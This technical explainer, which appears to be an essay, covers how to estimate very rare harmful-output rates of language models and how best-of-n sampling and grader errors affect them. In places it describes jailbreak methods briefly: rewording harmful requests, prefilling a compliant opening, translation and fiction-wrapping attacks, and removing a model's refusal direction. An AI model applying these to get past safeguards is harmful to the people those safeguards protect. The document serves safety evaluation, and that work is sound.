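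The researchers' estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000, and overall they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct counts can only check rates down to about one in 10,000, and the comparison excludes requests that produced no harmful outputs in 10,000 samples. The researchers also estimate much lower rates, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request, which no feasible direct count could confirm.

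They used the method to test how much wording matters. Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrote each of 309 requests 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one original request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated harmful-output rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For a rewrite asking for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimated rate was 28%. This was the highest estimate among the 25 rewrites, so it isn't typical and is more likely to be too high. But direct sampling from the highest-rated rewrites broadly confirmed the estimates. A residual rate measured on one wording can therefore be far too low for another wording of the same request.

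### Extrapolating from where harm is common

Logit-path extrapolation, introduced in May 2026, also uses a less safe model, but it measures the rate at several points between the two models and extends the trend. Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, using a variant with its internal refusal direction removed as the less safe model.

At each step, the method takes a weighted average of the two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. It then samples a token from the resulting probabilities. A mixing coefficient of 0 gives the less safe variant, and 1 gives the original. When the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm was roughly linear in the mixing coefficient.

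To find where to start the line, the developers moved from the original towards the less safe variant in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 outputs at each step, until at least half the outputs complied with the request. They then moved back towards the original, drawing 13 to 100 outputs per step, until none complied. Finally, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extended it to the original model.

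The researchers used 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and kept those with no compliance in 100 outputs from the original model. They tested whether the method could distinguish requests that got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 outputs from requests that got none. It matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs. This result applies only to sorting requests by risk, which a method can do well even if every rate it gives is ten times too high.

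### ALE in three steps

Reichherzer and colleagues developed ALE to estimate the rate itself from labelled outputs at a single point. Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B that they fine-tuned to write secure code for comparing two secret tokens. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, because the test's running time can reveal information about the secret. Both the base and the fine-tuned model fail so rarely that 2,000 outputs usually contain no failures.

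The first step is to amplify the failure. Fine-tuning changed the log-probability of every possible next token, and ALE reverses that change and continues past the base model. Write M for the base model, N for the fine-tuned one, u for a token and h for the text so far. Then

ln p_α(u|h) = ln p_M(u|h) + α · [ ln p_M(u|h) − ln p_N(u|h) ] − ln Z_α(h),

where Z_α(h) makes the probabilities of the next token sum to one. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the base model at α = 0. In the main example, failures become common at α values of 3 and above.

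The second step is to find the best α for the measurement. Too little amplification gives too few failures, while too much pushes the failure rate towards 100%, where the curve flattens. ALE chooses α without labelling any outputs. It draws 128 outputs at each of a range of values, estimates the KL divergence from the base model, and converts that divergence to a rough failure rate by treating the model as if it had only two outputs, failure and success.

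This conversion needs the base rate, which is unknown but can be roughly estimated from where the divergence levels off. As the earlier two-output example showed, making an output with base probability p0 certain takes ln(1/p0) nats, so the divergence should level off at that value when the model always fails. A plateau of 11.5 nats, for instance, suggests a base rate of about one in 100,000. Changes in which failures the model produces also add to the divergence and make the estimate of p0 too low, so ALE uses it only to choose α, which was 4.5 in the main example.

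The third step is to estimate the failure rate from new outputs at that α. Of 1,024 labelled outputs, 124 (12.1%) were failures. ALE also calculates how quickly each failing output's log-probability changes with α, and averages these values over the failures to get the slope of the log failure rate. This calculation is closely related to the slope identity for the tilted distribution. ALE then extends a line with this slope from the measured rate down to the base and fine-tuned models.

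Small errors in the slope matter over that distance. If the slope were 1.5, going from α = 4.5 to α = −1 would multiply the rate by exp(−8.25), reducing it from 12.1% to about 0.003%. If the estimated slope were 10% too low, the estimated final rate would be 2.3 times too high.

### How accurate ALE is

The researchers compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and coding task, with rates down to about one in 100,000. The estimate was within a factor of three of the count in 37. In a related set of 49 short coding targets, they counted failures directly in 1,024 outputs per target and found none for 30 of the targets. A line fitted to four points with the same number of labels had a typical error of a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE. The comparison includes only cases with at least five directly counted failures, so it doesn't show how ALE performs at rates too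 low to count.

ALE can also apply importance sampling to the same labelled outputs. On short expressions, where the failures nearly always take the same form, this worked about as well as extending the line. On longer functions, it sometimes failed badly. In one task, the fine-tuned model's true failure rate was 0.012%, and none of its failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures. Importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, while the extended line's estimate was 31% too high. The extended line was also inaccurate on two other function targets, where its estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high.

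More amplification doesn't necessarily improve importance sampling. When the researchers raised α by 3 beyond ALE's choice, the typical error was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. The output that had contributed 99.1% of that estimate at a slightly lower α no longer appeared in the sample. An amplified model can therefore fail very often without producing the particular failures that contribute most to the failure rate of the model under test.

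### How close this comes to a test of the formula

ALE and logit-path extrapolation mix one token at a time and rescale the probabilities at every step, so they don't give the same distribution as mixing whole outputs. If the mixing applied to whole outputs, and the fine-tuned model were exactly the base model tilted by a reward at strength s₁, each α would give the tilted distribution at strength −α · s₁. Positive values of α would then reward harm.

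Mixing whole outputs and mixing token by token can give very different harmful-output rates, as an invented example shows. A base model starts its answer with "Sure" or "Sorry", each half the time. After "Sure" it produces something harmful 20% of the time, and after "Sorry" it never does, so p0 is 10%. A safety reward then divides the odds of harm by 4, which lowers the rate to 2.7%. Suppose that change is reversed and extended three steps past the base model, to α = 3. Mixing whole outputs multiplies the base odds by 64, which raises the rate to 88%, while mixing token by token raises it to 58%.

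The gap comes from the first token. The safety reward lowered the probability of "Sure" only from 50% to 46%, so moving three times as far from 50% in the opposite direction raises it only to 62%, and the harmful-output rate can't exceed that. In the safety reward's direction, the two kinds of mixing give similar rates. At α = −2, one step beyond the fine-tuned model, the rate is 0.69% when mixing whole outputs and 0.65% when mixing tokens. The difference is therefore largest on the side where these methods measure.

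The straight lines are also an empirical finding, since the log failure rate of whole outputs need not change linearly with α even if the log-odds of each token do. In the main ALE example, a line through four points between α = 3.0 and α = 4.5 came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both the base and the fine-tuned model. But the line already missed the measured rates at higher α, and Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of its success to luck.

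The bend at high rates fits the earlier formula. With a constant gap, the curve is half as steep at a rate of 50% as it is when harm is rare, so a line drawn there is too shallow and gives too high a rate for the safer model. When the researchers measured one unit of α above ALE's choice, their estimates rose and only 6 of 35 were within a factor of three.

Other results fit the prediction less well. If the gap were constant, a line drawn from a rate of 12% would overestimate a true rate of 3 in 100,000 by a factor of about 2.4. But ALE's estimates for short expressions were 9% too low on average. Either the gap changes along these paths, or most of the measurements came from points where the rate was well below 12%.

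Reichherzer and colleagues also compared six fine-tuned versions of the same base model on one prompt, three trained towards the secure code and three towards the failure. Their failure rates followed different curves when plotted against α, but roughly the same curve over about four powers of ten when plotted against KL divergence from the base model.

We would expect this if each path mainly moves probability between failures and successes, because in a model with only two outputs the failure rate determines the divergence. But we can learn little from it about how quickly a safety reward removes harm. When the base model rarely fails, most of those four powers of ten must come from making failures more common. Removing rare failures barely changes the divergence, so two safer models could have very different residual rates and look the same on this plot.

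None of these experiments varied the strength of a safety reward. Reichherzer and colleagues trained on examples of secure or insecure code, and the less safe variant of Qwen 3 4B was made by editing the model's internals. The HarmBench experiment did at least measure compliance with harmful requests, whereas the ALE experiment's failures were all in code. A direct test would train one base model with the same safety reward at several strengths, and could use these methods to estimate rates too small to measure by counting.

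### Lower bounds that cannot be too high

All these estimates can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the true rate for a given prompt, judge and sampling setting. A language model's possible outputs form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the text so far. The method searches the tree for harmful text and adds up the probabilities of what it finds. It needs a judge that, once a text is harmful, keeps judging it harmful however it continues, so that the method can count all continuations of a harmful opening without exploring them.

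The search uses an internal direction associated with harm to pick branches likely to lead to harmful outputs. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less harm and the bound is lower, but still valid.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. After generating 1,000 tokens, the search had found harmful outputs with a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is a lower bound on the harmful-output rate. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found none and gave a 95% interval from 0 to 5.2%. The upper bound from sampling is more than 100,000 times the lower bound from the search. To prove that a stronger reward reduced the rate, a developer would need an upper bound for the stronger reward that is below the lower bound for the weaker one.

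The guarantee also depends on the judge. In this experiment, the judge counted any output that contained one of three chemical names as harmful, so it would have counted a refusal that named one.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

When the safety reward is strong, most of the remaining harm can come from a few prompts whose harmful-output rates fall slowly as the reward gets stronger, and a small test set may not include any of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They assume all the prompts come from the same distribution, so their forecast doesn't cover users who change their behaviour after release.

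One way to estimate very small rates is to measure the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each test prompt, then use the ten riskiest prompts to fit a power law relating −ln p to the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, p will be about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

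The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts was too low in 72%. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword rather than of any harmful answer, because a model can calculate the former without generating thousands of outputs.

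Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with importance sampling, which estimates the probability that a model produces any output the judge labels harmful. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were close.

### The judge can change the answer

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without changing the wording. They calculated the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, using three automatic methods and an informal check by hand.

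| Method | Share of requests with at least one success in 100 outputs |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring refusal, specificity and convincingness | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Keyword matching counted some incoherent answers as successes because they didn't contain a refusal. Taking 100 outputs per request also makes a false positive more likely, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100 harmless outputs.

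The disagreement between judges varies by attack, so no fixed conversion factor would correct it. In the same paper, attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching but 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. Many of the answers just translated the request back into English. For another attack, which wraps the request in a fictional story, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to Qwen3-30B.

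Judge errors matter more as the true rate falls. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of safe ones. Using this judge on the earlier example, with p0 = 10% and a gap of 1, gives these rates.

| Strength s | True residual rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.075% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.10% |

The measured curve levels off at 0.1%, although the true rate keeps falling. An apparent floor can therefore come from the judge, as well as from the grader or from prompts that respond slowly. At s = 10, more than 99% of the flagged outputs are safe, so reading a few dozen of them would show that the judge is flagging safe outputs.

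Something similar happened in one of ALE's coding tasks, where a program had to read a file safely even if the file was malicious. In one late version of the model, 8 of 100,000 outputs failed the tests. All 8 programs used the safe method for reading the file but didn't handle the resulting error correctly. No program failed by reading the file unsafely, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of that failure is 0.003%.

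## What does best-of-n sampling achieve, and what does it cost?

Best-of-n sampling needs no training, and its strength is set by the number of samples, n. If the grader always scores safe outputs above harmful ones, the residual rate on a single prompt falls exponentially with n. The average over many prompts can fall much more slowly, because the base model answers some prompts harmfully nearly every time. Those prompts also account for most of the samples needed.

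### One prompt

With such a grader, best-of-n returns a harmful output only when all n draws are harmful. The draws are independent, so

residual rate = p0^n.

Four samples reduce the harmful-output rate to 0.01% for a prompt with p0 = 10%, but only to 66% for a prompt with p0 = 90%, which needs 44 samples to get below 1%. Reaching a target rate t takes ln t / ln p0 samples, rounded up. At p0 = 99%, a target of 1% takes 459 samples.

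Each extra sample multiplies the residual rate by p0, so it helps least where the base model is most dangerous. The tilt behaves differently, because each extra unit of strength divides the odds of harm by exp(D) at any base rate. We can find the strength that matches a given n by setting the two odds equal:

s · D = (n − 1) · ln(1/p0) + ln(1 + p0 + … + p0^(n−1)).

Drawing four samples is equivalent to s · D = 7.0 on a prompt with p0 = 10%, but only to s · D = 1.4 on a prompt with p0 = 99%. As p0 approaches 100%, the equivalent s · D approaches ln n, so on the worst prompts, doubling the number of samples adds only about 0.7/D to the equivalent strength s.

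If the grader has only two scores, pass and fail, and we break ties at random, this match is exact. Best-of-n and the tilt then both change the total probabilities of passing and failing outputs, but not the relative probabilities within each group. With many different scores, the match is no longer exact, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the tilt also uses their sizes.

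### Many prompts

Suppose the prompts in a test set have base rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average residual rate is then the integral of p^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). It takes 99 samples to reach 1% and 999 to reach 0.1%, so each tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many samples. The average follows a power law even though the rate for each prompt falls exponentially with n.

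Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain when this happens. They study repeated attempts at a task, such as a maths problem, where one success is enough. Here a success is a safe output, so the chance of success on one attempt is q = 1 − p0. They prove that if the density of prompts near q = 0 is close to C · q^(b−1), the share of failures after n attempts is approximately

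C · Γ(b) · n^(−b)

for large n, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. They also prove the converse under mild assumptions, so a power law in the average implies a density of this form. An even spread has C = 1 and b = 1, which gives 1/n.

The exponent b depends only on how common prompts that almost always produce harmful outputs are. We calculated the exact averages for three densities and for a set in which every prompt has the same harmful-output rate.

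| Samples n | Every prompt at 50% | Few hard prompts (density 2q, b = 2) | Even spread (b = 1) | Many hard prompts (density 1/(2√q), b = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.1% | 27% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.0002% | 0.1% | 2.8% |

In the last column, each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many samples.

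The remaining harm is also concentrated in very few prompts. With p0 spread evenly and n = 99, half of it comes from the 0.7% of prompts with p0 above 99.3%. If the base model never gives a safe answer to some prompts, the harmful-output rate can't fall below their share of the set, because best-of-n can only return outputs that the base model produces.

The power law disappears if no prompt has a base rate close to 100%. With base rates spread evenly between 0 and 90%, the average harmful-output rate is 0.9^n/(n + 1), which is 0.02% at n = 44. Extending the spread to 100% raises it to 2.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a case in data on repeated attacks against Llama 3 8B, where the attackers' failure rate fell faster than any power law because they eventually succeeded on every prompt.

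They also predict the average from the distribution of single-attempt rates instead of fitting a line to the average. This reduced the relative error in the exponent by a factor of about ten on simulated data. A safety developer could do the same by estimating p0 for each prompt from a batch of outputs and fitting a distribution to the estimates. If every output in a prompt's batch is harmful, the batch shows only that p0 is close to 100%, so the prediction at large n depends on the shape the developer assumed for the distribution near 100%.

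### How far best-of-n moves the model

Papers often report the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation gives each output a rank u, the share of base outputs that score lower. If no two outputs tie and each one is very unlikely, the ranks of base outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1. The highest of n ranks has density n · u^(n−1), so the log of its ratio to the base density is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. The average of ln u for the highest rank is −1/n, which gives the formula.

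*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n picks the worse one with probability 1/2^n, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

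The same calculation works for any pass/fail grader. The true divergence is

KL = p0^n · ln(p0^(n−1)) + (1 − p0^n) · ln( (1 − p0^n)/(1 − p0) ),

which never exceeds −ln(1 − p0), the price of removing all harm. The table gives the smallest n that brings each prompt's rate to 1% or less.

| Base rate p0 | Samples n | Residual rate | True KL (nats) | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.0% | 0.071 | 0.193 |
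| 50% | 7 | 0.78% | 0.647 | 1.089 |
| 90% | 44 | 0.97% | 2.23 | 2.81 |
| 99% | 459 | 0.99% | 4.50 | 5.13 |

The error grows as n increases past these values. At p0 = 10% and n = 1,000, the true divergence is 0.105 nats, but the formula gives 5.9. Someone relying on the formula would conclude that best-of-n had changed the model drastically, when it had only removed the harmful tenth of the outputs.

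The formula is more accurate when the grader gives fine-grained scores. Beirami and colleagues show that, when all scores differ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. Long answers usually have tiny probabilities, but a stock refusal may have a large one. If the top-scoring output is a refusal with a base probability of 20%, then at n = 100 the divergence is at most about 1.6 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.6. The researchers propose an estimator that corrects for this using the base model's probability of the selected output.

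They also show that best-of-n beats a single base output in at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons, which is 80% for n = 4. Such win rates are a common measure of success, and whether best-of-n is judged optimal depends on the measure. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that theoretical work had judged best-of-n suboptimal for expected true reward. They prove that it is optimal for win rate, given a suitable n and mild conditions on the base model and the grader.

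Win rate is no better than average reward at tracking rare harm. With a pass/fail grader, p0 = 10%, and ties counted as half a win, going from n = 2 to n = 4 raises the win rate only from 54.5% to 55.0% but cuts the harmful-output rate by a factor of 100.

### Getting closer to the tilted distribution

Soft best-of-n, which picks one of n draws with probability proportional to exp(s · r), approaches the tilted distribution as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining distance:

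KL(tilted‖soft) ≤ ln(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(s · r) over base outputs, divided by the square of its mean. The distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general.

The number of samples can still be large, because V can grow exponentially with s. For scores between 0 and 1, n ≥ (exp(s) − 1)/(4ε) guarantees a distance of at most ε. With ε = 0.01, that is 160 samples at s = 2, about 3,700 at s = 5 and 550,000 at s = 10. Easy prompts need far fewer. For a pass/fail grader at s = 5, 11 samples are enough when p0 = 10% (V = 0.11), and about 3,500 are enough when p0 = 99% (V = 35).

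Plain best-of-n has no such guarantee. In the paper's example with three outputs, where the best one has a base probability of 5%, best-of-n stays well below the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n is about 50. The soft version comes close to that trade-off with fewer samples, as long as s is not too high.

Soft best-of-n can have a much higher harmful-output rate than the tilted distribution even when the two distributions are close. With p0 = 10%, a pass/fail grader, s = 10 and n = 4, soft best-of-n is within 0.03 nats of the tilted distribution, but its residual rate is 0.011%, about 21 times the tilted rate. This is because all four draws are harmful 0.01% of the time, and the output is then harmful whichever one is chosen. Plain best-of-4 has a slightly lower rate, 0.010%, because it always picks a safe output when there is one. The argument for softening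 depends on the grader making mistakes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that softening reduces overoptimisation, especially when the grader is poor.

Best-of-Poisson replaces s and n with a single setting, μ. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draw a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, add one, and run best-of-n with that many samples. Randomising n turns the powers u^n into an exponential in u, which is the shape of the tilt. The density of the selected output's rank is

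(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)).

At any μ, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model was at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. This result assumes scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover a pass/fail grader.

For a pass/fail grader, a random n is a poor choice. Averaging p0^n over the random number of samples gives a residual rate of

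p0 · exp(−μ(1 − p0)).

With p0 = 10% and an average of four samples (μ = 3), the residual harmful-output rate is 0.67%, or 67 times the rate of best-of-4. Most of this comes from the 5% of requests that get only one sample. Matching best-of-4 would take an average of 8.7 samples.

### The BeaverTails experiment

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close best-of-n comes to the tilted distribution on a safety task. They used BeaverTails prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, took Zephyr-7B as the base model, and built the grader from the same model. They ran best-of-n with n from 1 to 10,000 and computed its KL divergence with an estimator from Beirami's team.

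They estimated the theoretical limit as described earlier, from 10,000 base outputs per prompt, at strengths from 0.1 to 100. They also trained the model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), and tried 13 combinations of settings for each. The table shows the largest gain in average reward at any KL divergence up to 9.14 nats.

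| Method | Largest reward gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% |
| GRPO, best of 13 runs | 2.117 | 77% |
| PPO, best of 13 runs | 2.084 | 75% |

Gains were fairly consistent across the GRPO runs, from 1.886 to 2.117, but ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 across the PPO runs. Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit at every KL divergence tested, and both trained models stayed well below it. This shows that the base model could already produce the higher-scoring outputs.

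The close match in the table at 9.14 nats is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate of the limit there depends almost entirely on the top-scoring output among the 10,000 for each prompt, which is also the output that best-of-10,000 returns, so the two numbers would have been close whatever the true limit was. The match at lower divergences is better evidence.

The experiment didn't measure harmful-output rates, and we can't infer them from reward gains. If harmful outputs score 6 points below safe ones on average, the GRPO model's whole 0.6-point shortfall could come from a harmful-output rate 10 percentage points higher, or from refusals that score slightly lower, with no increase in harm. Similarly, even the 0.04-point gap between best-of-n and the limit could correspond to a harmful-output rate 0.7 percentage points higher.

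The result supports a ranking by reward, because at the same KL divergence, best-of-n found outputs that this grader preferred. A ranking by harm would require running a separate judge on the selected outputs.

### Searching while the model writes

Best-of-n scores an output only when it is complete, so it generates even bad answers in full. An alternative is to score unfinished answers and continue only the promising ones. In the simplest version, blockwise best-of-n, the model writes several candidates for the next block of text and continues from the best one. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence to best-of-n with a tenth as many samples.

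Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *SAFFRON-1* on Llama 3 8B, with Llama Guard 3 1B as the grader. They used a prefilling attack, which forces the model to begin with a compliant opening such as "Step 1: Prepare the content:". The model could then continue for up to 32 tokens.

Standard search methods did worse than best-of-n for the same amount of computation, because they call the grader separately for every candidate token. In one test, doubling the number of branches in a beam search reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 56% but raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations (TFLOP). With best-of-n, the attack's success rate was about 50% at 90 TFLOP.

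Saffron-1 replaces the grader with a model that predicts the scores of all possible next tokens in one call. The researchers trained it on 4 million Llama Guard scores, one for each token in a set of existing conversations. At each step, the search holds N unfinished answers, considers the likely next tokens for each, and keeps the N continuations with the highest predicted scores. It excludes tokens missing from the training data because their predicted scores are meaningless.

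With the same computing budget for every defence, the attack succeeded at these rates on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.660 | 0.897 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.435 | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.415 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-n | 0.285 | 0.582 |
| Saffron-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 |

The team also estimates that reducing the success rate to about 0.4 takes 60 TFLOP with Saffron-1 and 190 TFLOP with the strongest alternative. The estimate is based on a tenth of the HEx-PHI prompts. The published rates for this subset are all multiples of 1/32, so it probably contained about 32 prompts, which is too few for a precise comparison.

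The search width N, which is the number of unfinished answers, plays a role similar to n. The second column below shows the measured success rate on HEx-PHI. The third shows 0.897^N, the rate best-of-N would achieve with an accurate grader if every prompt had the same base rate.

| Width N | Saffron-1 | 0.897^N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.827 | 0.897 |
| 2 | 0.742 | 0.805 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.647 |
| 8 | 0.558 | 0.419 |
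| 16 | 0.497 | 0.176 |
| 32 | 0.382 | 0.031 |
| 64 | 0.336 | 0.001 |

Saffron-1 does better than the formula at widths 1 and 2, probably because it can steer an answer partway through. At larger widths it does much worse. Each doubling of the width cuts the success rate by only about 14% on average, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.22. If that trend continued, reaching a success rate of 1% would take a width in the hundreds of millions.

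We would expect a slow decline like this if the forced opening makes a safe continuation very unlikely on many prompts. The decline doesn't prove this, because the N answers in a search often share their openings and so aren't independent draws. Grader mistakes would also slow the decline.

### Stopping at the first safe output

Best-of-n always generates n samples, even if the first one is safe. With a pass/fail grader, we can instead draw one output at a time and stop at the first that passes. If each output fails with probability p0, this takes 1/(1 − p0) draws on average, which is 1.1 when p0 is 10%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%.

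With a limit of n draws, the residual rate is still p0^n, and the average number of draws is

(1 − p0^n)/(1 − p0).

For p0 = 90% and n = 44, this is 9.9 draws instead of 44.

The saving is much larger over a varied set of prompts. If base rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average number of draws per prompt is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which would be infinite without a limit. Raising the limit from n = 99 to n = 999 reduces the average harmful-output rate from 1% to 0.1%, but increases the average number of draws by less than half, from 5.2 to 7.5, because most prompts need only a few draws and only the hardest ones approach the limit.

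### Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution

A similar procedure, rejection sampling, produces the tilted distribution exactly. We draw an output y and accept it with probability exp(s · (r(y) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible score. If we reject it, we draw again. The average number of draws is exp(s · r_max)/Z.

For a pass/fail grader whose two scores differ by 1, this comes to

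1 / (1 − p0 + p0 · exp(−s)).

At p0 = 99%, the number of draws is 60 at s = 5 and nearly 100 at s = 10. It can never exceed 1/(1 − p0), so after a certain point a higher strength requires almost no extra draws. If scores are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the number of draws grows roughly in proportion to s, reaching 10 at s = 10.

The average number of draws is highest when the grader gives much higher scores to outputs that the base model rarely produces. If the top-scoring output has a base probability of one in a million, the average approaches a million draws as s increases. Rejection sampling also requires r_max, which is rarely known for a learned grader. If we set r_max too low, the acceptance rule fails for outputs that score above it, and if we set it too high, we reject more outputs than necessary.

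Rejection sampling takes at least exp(KL) draws on average, or about 400 for 6 nats and 22,000 for 10 nats. This is because the logarithm of the average number of draws equals the largest value of ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) over all outputs. The KL divergence is the average of the same quantity over the tilted distribution, so it can't be larger. The upper bound on best-of-n's divergence implies that reaching 10 nats takes at least 60,000 samples.

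This is why developers train models for large changes, such as a new writing style. Training takes a lot of compute once, but each request then needs only one draw. Removing harm alone takes much less divergence, so best-of-n sampling can be practical unless p0 is very high.

### Waiting time

A developer can reduce the wait by drawing samples in parallel. The user then waits for the slowest of the n outputs and for the grader, but the developer still has to generate all n outputs. Drawing one at a time until an output passes uses less compute but takes longer. If an output takes 5 seconds to write and half a second to grade, and p0 = 90%, this method takes 10 draws and 55 seconds on average.

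Drawing outputs in small batches is a compromise. If we draw eight at a time and stop after the first batch that contains a safe output, we need an average of 1.8 batches, or about 14 draws, which take about 10 seconds.

All these methods add a delay that users of chatbots would notice even when p0 is low. A chatbot normally shows its answer as the model writes it, but here the user sees nothing until the grader has scored a complete output. Methods like Saffron-1 still add some delay, since the search may drop an unfinished answer in favour of another.

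### When nothing passes

The analysis so far assumes that best-of-n returns a harmful output when all n draws are harmful. Developers can instead send a stock refusal when no output passes the grader. If the grader is accurate, the residual rate is then zero at any n, and p0^n becomes the rate of stock refusals.

With a stock refusal as the fallback for failed samples, one draw is enough to remove all harm, and extra draws only reduce how often users get the stock refusal. On a prompt with p0 = 90%, they would get it 90% of the time with one draw and 1% of the time with up to 44. The other users get a safe answer written by the model, which may include useful advice or an explanation. For a request that deserves a refusal anyway, that benefit may not be worth the 10 draws needed on average.

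Abstaining also limits the damage from hard prompts. With base rates spread evenly and n = 99, the 1% of answers that would have been harmful become stock refusals, and most of these refusals are for prompts that the base model would have answered harmfully nearly every time. The only harmful outputs that still reach users are those the grader mistakenly passed. More draws don't remove these mistakes, and on a prompt where safe outputs are rare, each new draw is another chance for a harmful output to pass.

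## What happens when the grader makes mistakes?

A grader's mistakes can interrupt the exponential decline in two ways. If the grader gives some harmful outputs the same top score as safe ones, the residual rate levels off above zero. If its scores for harmful outputs vary more than its scores for safe outputs, a strong enough safety reward makes the rate rise again. Both effects depend on the highest-scoring harmful outputs, so the grader's average accuracy predicts them poorly.

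### The floor

Suppose a pass/fail grader accepts 95% of safe outputs and 5% of harmful ones. On a prompt with p0 = 10%, it accepts 855 safe outputs and 5 harmful ones out of 1,000 base outputs. The tilt doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs with the same score, so 5 in every 860 accepted outputs are harmful however large s becomes, which sets a floor of 0.58% on the harmful-output rate.

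In general, the odds of harm at the floor are

base odds × (share of harmful outputs accepted) / (share of safe outputs accepted).

This grader can divide the odds by at most 19. The table compares it with a grader that makes no mistakes. Both score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0.

| Strength s | Residual rate, no mistakes | Residual rate, 5% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.4% |
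| 2 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.075% | 0.66% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.58% |

The two graders result in nearly the same rate of harmful outputs up to s = 2, but by s = 10 the rate with one is more than a thousand times the rate with the other.

The floor also depends on the prompt. With the same grader, it is 0.05% when p0 is 1%, 5% when p0 is 50%, and 84% when p0 is 99%. On the worst prompts, safe outputs are so rare that even a small share of the harmful ones outnumbers them.

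Best-of-n reaches the same floor quickly. With p0 = 10% and ties broken at random, the harmful-output rate is 1.9% at n = 2 and 0.61% at n = 4. Sending a stock refusal when no draw passes the grader helps most when n is small. On a prompt with p0 = 99%, one draw gives the user a harmful output 5% of the time and a stock refusal 94% of the time. With up to ten draws, the harmful-output rate is 38%, and it approaches 84% as more draws are allowed.

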